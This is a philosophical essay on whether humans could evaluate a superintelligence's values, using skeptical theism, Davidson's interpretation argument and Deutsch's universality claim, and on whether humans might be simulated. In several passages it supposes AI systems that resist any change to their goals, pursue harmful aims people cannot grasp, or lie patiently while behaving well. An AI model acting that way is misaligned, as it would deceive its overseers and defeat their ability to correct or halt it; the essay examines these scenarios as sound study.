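# Judging a superintelligence's values, and whether humans might themselves be simulated creations

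## The two questions and the terms they need

A machine might one day think far better than any human. It would presumably want things and act to get them, and people would have to decide whether to help it, trust it or obstruct it. Philosophers disagree about whether people could tell if its values were good, partly because they disagree about what values are.

The second question is how far humans could trust their own sense of good and bad, or of what is real, if they were themselves simulated creations. If computers can run conscious minds inside simulated worlds, somebody may already have built such a world, and humans may live in it.

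The two questions overlap if we live in a simulation whose builders were far more capable than humans. People would then judge the builders using human values that the builders' choices had shaped, so the judgment would not be independent.

*The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers's reply to critics of his earlier article of the same name, discusses a suggestion by Jesse Prinz that connects the two topics. Prinz argued that if superintelligent machines are likely to arise at all, they have probably arisen already, and humans are probably simulated beings that they made. Chalmers has some sympathy with this reasoning but finds flaws in how Prinz uses it. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of universes at once and leave them unwatched, as scientists leave a program running overnight, and collect the statistics at the end. This affects how strongly to read "shaped",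 because makers who only picked some physical laws and left the universe to run would have shaped human values far less directly than makers who wrote human feelings line by line.

### Superintelligence, and what it is to evaluate one

Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest humans at almost everything. He counted social skills and general wisdom as part of this, as well as creativity in science. A chess computer does not qualify because it does only one thing. Companies and the scientific community can do what no single person can, but they do not qualify either, because they are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would run on and whether it would be conscious.

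He also left open the size of the gap. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any human, a passage Chalmers quotes at the start of the original *The Singularity*. In the reply, Chalmers describes a higher level, as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. A keen amateur can often follow a chess master's explanation of a move she would never have found, while a mouse can't follow any explanation. Whether humans could judge such a mind depends heavily on which comparison fits.

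A superintelligence could have "general wisdom" without having good values, because a mind could be superb at working out what morality requires and not care about it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would do ethics better than humans "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", meaning so far as reasoning and evidence can answer moral questions. But he also thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have one arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist every attempt to change that goal.

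To evaluate a mind's values is to find out what it values, understand why, and judge whether those values are good. Inspectors can know exactly what a mind values and still be wrong about whether those values are good. For example, a superintelligence might truthfully say that it wants to build a world without hardship. Inspectors might confirm this, study its plans, like what they see and let it go ahead. The result could be what Bostrom calls a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people now would judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

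With the paperclip machine people might have the opposite trouble. They could know its goal and condemn it without any idea how it came to have such a goal. (Even "why" has two senses here. A programmer's slip might explain what caused the machine to want paperclips, but it is no reason in favour of wanting them.)

### Two accounts of moral truth

The false utopia works as an example only if the inspectors' approval can be mistaken. Moral realists and constructivists disagree about what would make it mistaken.

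Sayre-McCord (2005), in *Moral realism*, begins by observing that "Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise" seems to report a fact, much as "Nyx is a black cat" does. Moral realists hold that moral claims do purport to report facts and that at least some of them get the facts right. Sayre-McCord notes that some accounts add that these facts are independent of human thought and practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes the traditional usage similarly: to be a realist about something is to hold that it exists independently of minds. This independence is what matters for judging a non-human mind, so this report uses "moral realism" to mean the view that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, including a superintelligence's.

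Constructivists also believe in moral truths, but hold that these follow from the attitudes of those who value things. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from the best-known formula, by the philosopher Sharon Street: the truth of a normative claim (a claim about what one ought to do or has reason to do) consists in its following from the practical point of view, which is the point of view of a creature that already values something. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, gives the example of a gifted woman with an odd preoccupation that other people consider a terrible waste. Given her preoccupation, it is good for her to buy a calculator. If she had no use for one, nothing about calculators would make buying one good.

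On this view, people can still be wrong about what is right. The woman could decide that an abacus would serve her better and be wrong by her own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* attributes constructivism's appeal to its promise to make moral truths independent of people's actual judgements but still binding on them. John Rawls's theory of justice shows how this could work. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, Rawls held that the principles of justice are those that free and equal citizens would agree to if they did not know who they were or what they deeply cared about. Actual citizens can easily misjudge what they would agree to under those conditions.

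Constructivists disagree about how much depends on the particular valuer. Kantians tend to think that valuing anything at all commits one to some moral requirements. Street, who follows Hume, holds that what is true for a creature depends on what that creature happens to value.

The question "could humans judge a superintelligence's values?" means different things to different people. A realist thinks there is a fact about whether those values are good, and that it is the same fact for humans and for the machine. For the realist, the question is whether human faculties can detect that fact, and they might be too limited to do so.

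A constructivist must first ask whose standpoint to judge from. Humans could ask whether the machine's aims fit what follows from human values, which is hard because people often don't know what follows from their own values. Or they could ask whether its aims are consistent with its other values. The paperclip machine presumably fails by the human standard and might pass by its own. On a Humean view, neither verdict shows the other to be wrong, while a Kantian would look for a requirement that binds both humans and the machine. So a realist who says humans couldn't judge the machine's values and a Humean who says they could may not disagree about human abilities.

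In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that morality might consist partly in the norms of a "cosmic host", meaning the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of the cosmos. If so, neither the human standpoint nor the machine's would settle moral questions. Some philosophers instead hold that moral claims express attitudes rather than report facts, but realism and constructivism give the most different answers.

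### Simulated people and their makers

A simulated person is a conscious being whose mind runs on a computer, with no biological brain outside it. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that humans are simulated persons. (The simulation argument, which is Bostrom's case for taking that claim seriously, is a separate thing.)

In this report, the "simulation hypothesis" means that no part of us exists in base reality (the level that nobody is simulating), except perhaps as computer code. *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes* (Gualeni, 2021) uses the term in the same way. Chalmers uses it more broadly, to cover both "biosims" and "pure sims", which he distinguishes in an excerpt from his book *Reality+* published in the magazine Nautilus. A biosim has an ordinary brain that receives its experiences from a computer, like a brain in a vat or Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, whose body lies in a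 pod. A pure sim has no body outside the simulation, like Agent Smith, the program who hunts Neo. Many people picture *The Matrix* when they think about simulation, which is misleading here because Neo is a biosim and this report's definition covers only pure sims.

The difference between a brain in a vat and a simulated person matters for values as well as facts. Whoever runs the vat controls what the brain sees and hears, but the brain may have developed its ways of thinking elsewhere. A simulated person's ways of thinking run on the makers' computer along with everything else, so the makers could have tampered with them, though they need not have.

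A simulated human would literally be an artificial intelligence. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, states the hypothesis as the idea that humans are "artificial intelligences living in a virtual reality". In a more popular essay for the Blog of the APA, *If We're Living in a Simulation, The Gods Might Be Crazy* (2024), he adds that one's friends, family and neighbours would be AI systems as well. The term applies because a human mind is intelligent if anything is, and a simulated one runs on a machine that somebody built. It sounds wrong to many people because they associate it with chatbots, or with something an engineer designed, but an artificial intelligence doesn't need a designer who planned its thoughts. Chalmers counts both brain emulation and artificial evolution among the routes to human-level AI, so a simulated human would qualify whether the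 makers had copied a brain cell by cell or had let minds evolve inside the program.

The label need not imply a lower moral status, either. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that some possible artificial intelligences differ from human beings in no morally relevant respect and would deserve similar moral consideration.

It is disputed whether there could be any simulated persons, because the definition requires consciousness. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, disputes arguments that move from a perfect simulation of every neuron to human experience in a pure sim. According to Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Godfrey-Smith suspects that felt experience may depend on biology, perhaps on electrical oscillations in neurons, which a computer could represent without having.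 Chalmers replies that the parts of a running computer really do affect one another in the same pattern, and that the pattern may be what matters. He favours this answer but considers the biological view a serious possibility. If the biological view is right, nobody is a simulated person, and a human could be living in a simulation only as a brain in a vat.

The makers are whoever would have created humans and their world if the hypothesis is true. They might be aliens, AI systems, or humanity's descendants simulating their own past. Schwitzgebel calls them gods because they could presumably delete the world, pause it or break its laws. He adds that such a god might be a foolish adolescent playing a game in his parents' basement. Power over a simulated world does not require a superior mind, so humans could be simulated even if no superintelligence made them.

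### Losing the reason for a belief

If people learned that makers had shaped their values, they would have evidence about where their moral beliefs came from. Such evidence works differently from evidence that a particular moral belief is false.

A parent thinks there is a 50% chance that their child has a fever. A thermometer reads 39 degrees. If that reading is nine times as likely with a fever as without one, the parent should now be 90% confident that the child has a fever. Then the parent discovers that the display has been stuck at 39 all week. A stuck display shows 39 whether or not the child has a fever, so the reading is not evidence either way, and the parent's confidence should return to 50% but not fall below it.

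Suppose instead that the thermometer works, but a nurse with a far better instrument finds a normal temperature, a result 99 times as likely in a healthy child as in a feverish one. If the two instruments err independently, the odds go from nine to one in favour of fever to eleven to one against, and confidence drops to about 8%, well below where it started. Epistemologists call the nurse's finding a rebutting defeater because it is evidence that the belief is false. The stuck display is an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason for the belief without providing evidence about whether the belief is true.

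A conclusion can undercut the beliefs that support it. Some physical theories predict Boltzmann brains, short-lived brains with humanlike experiences that form by chance in an infinite space. Chalmers points out that someone who concluded from physics that she was a Boltzmann brain would have to give up her scientific beliefs, including the ones that led her to that conclusion. She would lose her reason to think she is a Boltzmann brain, but she could still be one.

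Bostrom raises an undercutting doubt about human morality. He asks why, if moral truths are independent of what anyone wants, we should expect a species with an idiosyncratic evolutionary history and a troubled past to detect them more reliably than the far more capable members of the cosmic host. He does not claim that any particular human moral belief is false. A superintelligence that produced a sound argument against one belief, such as the belief that promises bind, would be offering the other kind of evidence, a reason to think the belief itself is false. Debunking arguments try to undercut a belief by showing that its causes had no connection with its truth.

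### The views in dispute

On the first question, some think a superintelligence's values would be beyond human judgement, while others think humans could judge them, at least in part. Others think humans should defer to the better mind instead of judging it. On the second, people disagree about how likely it is that humans are simulated, and about whether having makers would discredit human moral beliefs, beliefs about the physical world, or neither. They also disagree about the makers' character. Schwitzgebel thinks the suffering in the world points to makers who are cruel or grossly irresponsible, while Gualeni starts by assuming that a civilisation able to build such a world would probably be morally advanced too.

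## The view that a superintelligence's values would be beyond human judgement

Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people may lack the concepts they would need to judge what a superintelligence is doing. A mind far more intelligent than ours would have options that would never occur to a human. He can't give an example, because any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of. So he imagines that ants had somehow brought humans into their service, and asks what the ants should have told the humans to do.

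The computer scientist Conitzer is writing about alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people want. He counts humans as aligned with ants only if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. A kindly entomologist who looked after ants according to her own idea of their welfare would not count as aligned. He also assumes that the ants fully solve the technical problem, so the humans will keep to whatever arrangement the ants choose. This leaves the question of whether any arrangement would turn out well for the ants.

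### The anteater farms

Ants can at least understand that anteaters are bad. In one of Conitzer's stories, humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters, and the ants leave them free to pursue it as they like. The humans realize they can get more of this satisfaction by breeding anteaters, and their farms come to cover much of the land. They drop each anteater right beside an ant colony before spearing it, because that makes the kill more satisfying. Sometimes the anteater eats many ants first. This saddens the humans, but they keep the system because it gives them the most satisfaction on average.

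Conitzer says that if the ants understood this, they would think it worse than having no humans at all. But they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain one to them even afterwards. He contrasts this with the usual stories about badly instructed machines, such as the paperclip machine, where people could blame themselves because somebody could have foreseen what the machine would do. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and they will never learn why so many anteaters keep appearing.

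Suppose the ants had tried to evaluate their humans. They would have learned that humans love killing anteaters, and watched them kill one after another. Nearly everything the ants could observe would have supported a favourable verdict, but that verdict would have been wrong by their own standards. This is a problem for the hope that constructivism would make the task easier. The ants only have to apply what they already care about, and they still fail because they can't conceive of what the humans are doing.

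Rules strict enough to prevent anteater farms also stop the humans from treating disease. In several of the stories, a deadly fungus reaches the colonies. In one, humans may only tell the ants things. They can convey where the food and the predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and the fungus spreads. In another, humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the rest, but the rule forbids an antifungal drug because it is too far from anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

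In Conitzer's last story, a human Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because an ant able to think about such a trip would have to be different from what ants are. The question about the farms had an answer that the ants couldn't reach, but this one may have no answer at all. If so, asking whether a mind does what we would want is useless as a test.

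This view assumes that a superintelligence would be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Conitzer considers the reply that AI might not get that far ahead. Perhaps it would understand each subject about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study, in which case people with enough help could still have a useful say. He finds this hard to believe, partly because humans appeared so recently that it would be odd if they were already near the limit of intelligence, and partly because physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. The second reason seems weaker, because physicists who can't picture what an electron is doing can still calculate what a device will do, including whether it will explode.

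### Knowledge that might change what a mind wants

The farming humans have a simple aim, and only their methods are beyond the ants' understanding. A superintelligence's aims, however, might rest on something people don't know. The philosopher Tim Mulgan raises this possibility in *What might superintelligences value?*, a short piece published by Oxford University Press in 2015.

He starts from a disagreement between followers of Hume and followers of Kant. Humeans think that beliefs should change to fit the world, but that desires can't be rationally criticized, and that learning more only tells you how to get what you want. Kantians think that only some things are worth wanting, and that rational beings who knew enough would end up wanting the same things. Popular writing about superintelligence follows Hume, which is why it includes the example of a highly intelligent machine that wants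 only paperclips.

Mulgan describes how Kant's side might turn out to be right. Knowledge is useful to every rational agent, whatever its goals, so a superintelligence would try to understand the universe better than humans do. It might find a God, a cosmic purpose or a reason why the universe exists. Perhaps this discovery would change the desires of any rational agent, and the superintelligence would freely give up its old goals. Until we understand the universe ourselves, Mulgan says, we can't be confident that no such discovery is possible.

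Inspectors who knew exactly what the machine valued would then lack the facts that made those values worth having.

Mulgan thinks only human self-importance makes us assume that a machine which had found the purpose of the universe would treat people well, since the God it discovered might have no interest in us. Conitzer similarly worries that, if moral realism is true, the right thing to do might turn out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards of a particular kind. Mulgan adds that discovering the universe's purpose may be especially likely to change the desires of machines built to be friendly. To look after people reliably, a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals, pleasures and relationships. That would make it the kind of rational agent whose desires the discovery could change, which a mindless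 paperclip maker presumably would not be.

A reader's comment under the piece complains that the piece is unfair to Hume, who allowed that facts can change desires. Someone who wants a glass of gin and learns that it is petrol no longer wants to drink it. That's true, but the person still likes gin. Mulgan needs knowledge that would change what a mind wants for its own sake. He gives no example of such knowledge and doesn't estimate how likely it is, so he has shown only that it is possible. But the petrol example does show that new facts can change what someone tries to do, so even if Hume was right, a machine that knew far more than we do would keep changing its plans for reasons we couldn't follow.

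### The fawn and the fleas

Philosophers of religion have worked out in much more detail how one might judge a mind far above one's own, because many of them believe such a mind exists. Their argument is about suffering. Rowe's *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* (2006) returns to his 1979 example of a fawn that is burned in a forest fire started by lightning and lies in agony for five days before it dies. An all-powerful and good God could have prevented this, and would have done so unless allowing it was necessary for some greater good or for avoiding something at least as bad. But nobody can think of a good that would require the fawn to suffer for five days rather than four. Rowe concluded that there is probably no such good, and therefore probably no God.

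Stephen Wykstra published a reply to Rowe in 1984. If you look into a garage and see no dog, you can conclude that there isn't one, but you can't conclude that there are no fleas, because you probably wouldn't see them anyway. In the same way, Wykstra argued, failing to see a reason is evidence that there is none only if we would probably see one if it existed.

Wykstra compares God to a parent to argue that we should expect to miss God's reasons, just as we would miss the fleas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains that a baby cannot evaluate its parents' plans for its life, and that we are to God as the baby is to them. Wiser parents are also more likely to plan for goods in the child's distant future, so we should expect to miss more of a mind's reasons the better that mind is.

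Michael Bergmann reaches a similar conclusion. A gardener who has grown only habaneros, and has never seen one flower in early spring, can't conclude that no hot peppers flower then, as a gardener who had grown many kinds could. Bergmann says we likewise have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of are representative of all there could be, or that the ways we know of in which a good can depend on allowing an evil are representative of all such ways. He doesn't claim to know that they are unrepresentative, but he thinks it may well be that our understanding of value "falls miserably short of capturing all that is true about that realm". He also thinks atheists have as much reason as believers to accept this.

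Whether we could judge a superintelligence's values depends on what we are ignorant of. If we were ignorant only of the connections between actions and goods, we would be like a chess novice who knows that a grandmaster wants to win but can't see how a particular move helps. We couldn't follow the superintelligence's actions, but we could still judge its aims. Its values would be beyond our judgement only if we were missing some of the goods themselves, as we would be if Mulgan's machine had found its cosmic purpose.

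### How likely people would be to see a reason

Suppose a superintelligence does 200 things that look terrible, and half of them have a justifying reason. Let r be the chance that people would see the reason for an act if there was one. If r is 0.9, they find the reason for 90 of the 100 justified acts. That leaves 110 acts with no visible reason, and 10 of those are justified. So seeing no reason should lower their confidence that an act is justified from 0.5 to about 0.09. If r is 0.1, they find only 10 reasons. That leaves 190 acts with no visible reason, of which 90 are justified, and confidence falls only to about 0.47. In general it falls from 0.5 to (1 − r)/(2 − r). (This assumes that people never imagine a reason that isn't there, which is generous to people.)

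If r is 0, confidence stays at 0.5, and looking for a reason tells us nothing, like reading the stuck thermometer. Rowe and Wykstra can therefore agree about the fawn and about how evidence works, but still disagree because they assume different values of r.

Wykstra later gave his condition a numerical threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Perrine apply it to evidence strong enough to move someone from an open mind to belief. Seeing no reason can do that only if the chance of seeing none, if there is one, is below 0.5, so r must be above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, confidence that the act is justified drops to one in three. That seems a sensible threshold for calling the matter settled, but seeing no reason is still evidence when r is lower. With r at 0.4, confidence falls from 0.5 to about 0.38.

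Bergmann's version is harder to put into the formula because he says that r is unknown rather than low. Someone who treated every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely would have an average r of 0.5 and end up at one in three again. So if people handle not knowing r this way, a machine is still under some suspicion. A skeptical theist can refuse to put any probabilities on r because there is nothing to base them on, but then she can't say that the fawn's suffering is weak evidence, only that she doesn't know how strong it is.

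A long run of terrible-looking acts might seem to settle the question even if r is low. Suppose a machine has a good reason either for everything it does or for nothing, and people have an independent 0.1 chance of spotting each reason. After 20 acts with no visible reason, confidence that it has good reasons falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. Perrine and Wykstra reply to the same argument about God that unexplained evils count against a God who usually explains himself, but further ones add little once people have given up on that kind of God.

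To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that the machine has an even chance of being good, and that a good machine is equally likely to be open, meaning people see its reasons nine times in ten, or obscure, meaning they never see them. The first unexplained act lowers confidence that the machine is good from 0.5 to about 0.35, almost entirely by making the open kind unlikely. Further unexplained acts barely lower it, and it never drops below one third.

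The starting figure of 0.5 matters too. The God of the argument is perfectly good by definition, but nobody can assume that about a machine. If Bostrom is right that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, many people will start well below 0.5. Someone who starts at 0.1, and takes r to be 0.1, ends up at about 0.09. She has learned almost nothing by looking for a reason, and she should go on distrusting the machine. Even if its values are beyond human judgement, that is no reason to think they are good.

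In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher identifies a further difference between God and a superintelligence. Believers hold that God made the whole universe, so everything they see is some evidence of what God wants, but people would have seen only a little of what a superintelligence does. Danaher takes this as a reason to be more sceptical about the superintelligence. He also notes that sceptical theists warn against concluding that what looks bad is bad, while AI pessimists warn against concluding that what looks good is good. The same reasoning supports both warnings, because if people could easily miss a reason that would excuse an apparent atrocity, they could also miss one that would condemn an apparent kindness.

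### Parents explain themselves, and children grow up

Rowe thinks the parent analogy is a "dismal failure" for the people who use it. Loving parents may have to leave a sick child in hospital among strangers, taking foul-tasting medicine without understanding why. But they visit, comfort the child, and help it understand as much as it can. If God were like a loving parent, people who suffered terribly would at least have some sense of his presence, but many report none.

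This affects r, because a child can learn a reason either by working it out or by being told. If people have a 0.1 chance of working out a superintelligence's reason themselves, and a good machine would have a 0.8 chance of explaining it to them when they fail, then r is 0.82. If people have neither found a reason nor heard one, their confidence that the act is justified should fall from 0.5 to about 0.15. Even if people had no chance of working out the reason themselves, the silence of a machine that could talk would be evidence that an apparent atrocity was unjustified.

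Children also grow up, and a woman of thirty can look back on her weeks in hospital and check whether her parents had a good reason. Rowe argues similarly about God that if suffering is for some good to the sufferers, people should be able to recognise that good once it arrives. So r should rise over time, and the longer people go without finding a reason, the less likely it seems that one exists.

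Bergmann replies that silence might serve some good we don't know about. Rowe accepts that he can't rule this out, and admits that such objections have "somewhat diminished" his confidence in concluding that there is no reason because we can't see one. But the same reply could be used to defend any mind, including a malicious one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the general problem to the one faced by astronomers who added extra circles to Mars's orbit to keep it going round the Earth. The additions fitted the data, but nobody had an independent reason to expect them. The claim that a mind has a good reason, and also a good reason for not telling us, likewise needs independent support. We would want to know why a machine clever enough to have the reason couldn't give even a rough idea of it.

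Conitzer could answer that nobody can explain an anteater farm to an ant, and that ants don't grow up into people. A baby has a human brain and will one day have an adult's concepts, whereas Conitzer assumes that humans will keep roughly the brains they have now. If he is right about the size of the gap, explanation would fail and time would help very little. Rowe could still say that comfort doesn't require understanding. Parents comfort babies who have no idea what is happening to them, and a vet can calm a dog without explaining the operation. A superintelligence that cared about people could presumably comfort them too. Doing so wouldn't prove that it cared, because a machine that wanted to keep people quiet could also comfort them, but failing to do so would count against it.

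### Whether anyone could still act

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* calls another objection the most pressing. A skeptical theist comes across a boy drowning in a pond. For all she knows, his death is necessary to prevent some greater evil or to secure some greater good. So it seems that she has no reason to pull him out. Scott Sehon, in a passage that Danaher quotes, says that such a theist "should have no confidence in her moral judgments" and no idea when to allow suffering. Nobody making this objection thinks that people really should stand and watch. They think it shows that something is wrong with skeptical theism. (Critics also say that the view leads to doubt about far more than morality, since God might have unseen reasons to deceive us about anything.)

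Some skeptical theists answer that what a person ought to do depends on what she knows. The bystander knows that the boy is drowning and knows of nothing that would justify leaving him, so leaving him would be wrong. Others say that nobody, theist or not, knows all the consequences of rescuing a child. Daniel Howard-Snyder argues that how much this matters depends on one's moral theory. If one's duty depends on consequences that nobody can foresee, everyone should be in doubt about their duty, believers and atheists alike. If it doesn't, skeptical theism gives no new cause for doubt.

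These answers work well for an atheist, but less well for someone who believes that God never permits an evil without a good reason. If the unseen consequences of rescuing a drowning boy are as likely to count for the rescue as against it, they cancel out, and the atheist can decide based on the visible fact that the boy is drowning. They don't cancel out for the believer, because she believes that if the boy does drown, there will have been a justification for letting him.

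Wykstra's 1984 paper helps her by distinguishing the good of allowing something bad from any good the bad thing itself does. A parent could prevent a bad mark by forcing a child to do homework. Leaving it to the child gives the child a chance to become responsible, even though a bad mark would do no good. Likewise, God might have a reason to leave the boy's rescue up to the bystander without having any use for the boy's death. In that case, the bystander wouldn't defeat God's purpose by pulling him out.

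Operators who could switch off a superintelligence would be in a different position from the woman at the pond. Suppose the machine starts to drain the reservoir that supplies a town, and the operators can see no reason for it. The homework distinction doesn't help them, because the machine is doing the harm itself rather than standing back so that people can prevent it. If they were already certain that the machine was good, they would take the draining as a sign that there was a reason for it, and they would think the same about everything else it did. This is the paralysis Sehon describes, and it comes much more from their certainty about the machine than from their ignorance of its reasons.

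Operators who began with an open mind could do better. With r at 0.1 they would still think it nearly as likely as not that the draining was justified, so they would have to ask which mistake would be worse. Halting the machine for a week usually does less harm than leaving a town without water. The operators have no more reason to expect a hidden disaster from stopping it than from letting it carry on, which answers a thorough sceptic's objection that the machine may have been preventing something worse. They do know that the town needs its water, so they could halt the machine without judging its values at all.

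## The view that humans could judge a superintelligence's values

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks a human mind could understand anything a greater mind could, given enough time and memory. In his view, humans could never be in the position of ants, which couldn't understand an anteater farm however patiently somebody explained it.

### Minds that can explain anything

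Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues from a result in the theory of computation. A computer is universal if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, though it may need far more time and some extra memory. Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation and that human brains are universal too. He concludes that humans can think anything a machine can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which he expects technology to remove.

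*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) supports the claim that human brains are universal. Many people learn to use formal systems that are provably universal, some with fewer than two dozen rules, and they couldn't do so if they weren't universal themselves.

If Deutsch is right, Conitzer's comparison with ants fails. On Deutsch's view, humans can create explanations and ants can't, but no machine could have a similar advantage over humans. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he likens belief in things that only superhumans could explain to belief in the supernatural. That seems hasty, because chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory and nobody thinks this makes it supernatural. Deutsch would presumably reply that chimpanzees don't explain anything, so their limits don't show what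 a creature that does explain things might fail to understand.

A commenter in the same discussion objects that computing something is different from understanding it. He says that with an endless notebook and endless time, he could probably work out an enormous number by following rules and still not understand the result. Deutsch needs a further claim, that any mind able to create explanations can understand every explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states a version of this claim as a conjecture, without arguing for it. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to how a certain class of intelligence behaves, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The weak form would not help much here, because people could understand nearly everything a machine did and still miss its equivalent of the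 anteater farms.

Even under the strong form, a person might not have time to understand a superintelligence's plan. If the full explanation ran to ten billion words, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 228 years to finish it. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch accepts such limits. He says that people die, so they can have only so many conversations, and that some problems about finding the shortest route between cities would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that people can add hardware to their brains and think as fast as any machine.

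But somebody has to design that hardware. If the superintelligence designs it, people have to trust the machine before they can judge it, and if people design it, they may have to decide what to do about the machine long before they finish. Another commenter points out that an upgraded version of himself might come to understand anything, but couldn't explain it to his present self, any more than he could explain the physics of semiconductors to himself at kindergarten age. The upgraded self might also care about different things, and like Conitzer's space-travelling ant, it might have changed too much to judge by its original values.

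Patel also asks whether the fifth or more of American adults who score at the lowest level on a literacy survey are universal explainers if they couldn't explain quantum computing. Deutsch thinks that nearly all of them could learn it, and that culture and lack of interest stop them rather than their brains. He compares them to an acquaintance who could learn Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. This may be true, but people can't use a skill they never acquire to judge a machine.

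Deutsch's argument would therefore prove that humans could eventually understand any reason a superintelligence has. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns Americans not to imagine that humans would meet a superintelligence as intellectual equals. That warning could be right even if Deutsch is right about what humans can understand in principle, because people might not understand the machine's plan until, say, thirty years after it had succeeded.

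### Making sense of a mind

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asks whether other speakers could think in a way that nobody could translate into our language. His answer bears on whether a superintelligence could have values that made no sense to people at all, though he wasn't writing about machines.

He starts with two friends watching a ketch. One of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place.) She may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if her eyesight is good and nothing blocks her view, she probably uses the word "yawl" differently. Her friend works out what she means by assuming she sees roughly what he sees.

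An interpreter who knows nothing of a foreign language can't tell what its speakers believe until she understands their sentences, and she can't understand their sentences without knowing much of what they believe. Davidson thinks she can begin only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true, as far as she can tell. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, although Davidson insists that it isn't optional. According to *Conceptual schemes* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks that what a belief is about depends partly on what causes it. This would help people interpret a superintelligence, since some of the same things, such as rain, would cause both its beliefs and theirs.

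Davidson concludes that we could never have good grounds for saying that somebody else's beliefs or concepts were completely unlike ours. The stranger the speakers seemed in translation, the more reason the interpreter would have to suspect the translation.

He says much less about values, but the argument can extend to them. Suppose a machine spends every night moving gravel from the right side of a yard to the left. People can say that it values having gravel on the left only if they also attribute to it mostly sensible beliefs about where the gravel is and what its arm does. If no such account fitted its behaviour, they would have no more reason to attribute values to the machine than to a landslide.

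This could mean that wholly alien values are impossible, or only that people could never recognise them. Davidson's argument supports the second claim, because it concerns what an interpreter could have grounds to say. He explicitly refuses to conclude that all speakers share a single way of thinking. The first claim would also require that nothing has values unless humans could interpret it, which is hard to believe. A four-year-old understands a lot of what her parents say but nothing of their worries about the mortgage, yet those worries are real. People would probably mistake a machine with wholly alien values for a device that behaved oddly, which could be very dangerous.

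A superintelligence could also share billions of beliefs with humans, about things like the depth of rivers and the boiling point of water, and still disagree with them about what matters. It might not care whether humans suffer, for example. The shared beliefs would still give an interpreter enough agreement to work with, and people can understand a value without sharing it, as they do with the paperclip machine.

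A superintelligence could also lie, whereas Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that speakers hold true. People would have to compare what the machine said with what it did over a long time, and a patient liar might behave well throughout. So Davidson gives people good reason to expect that they could partly understand any values they could recognise as values, but no reason to expect that those values would be good.

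### Whether a superintelligence would reason its way to ethics

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The thesis fits his use of "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A chess program that gets better at finding winning moves doesn't become more likely to aim for a draw. If the thesis is true, people can infer almost nothing about a machine's final goals from the fact that it is very intelligent.

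Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows, using claims that Bostrom accepts. He first points out that goals are hard to specify. An instruction to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't settle whether staples count, whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts, or whether a thing is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because all the paper and all the people have been turned into paperclips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question ahead of time, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

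Reasoning one's way to a new goal sounds impossible, for a reason Petersen traces to Hume. If a machine revises its goal because the goal falls short of some standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it revises the goal without any standard, the change is random. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, which means fitting beliefs and aims together so that they support one another. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide a mind but too formal to be a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to care about warmth more than money, we think he has a better goal, not just a better way of reaching the old one.

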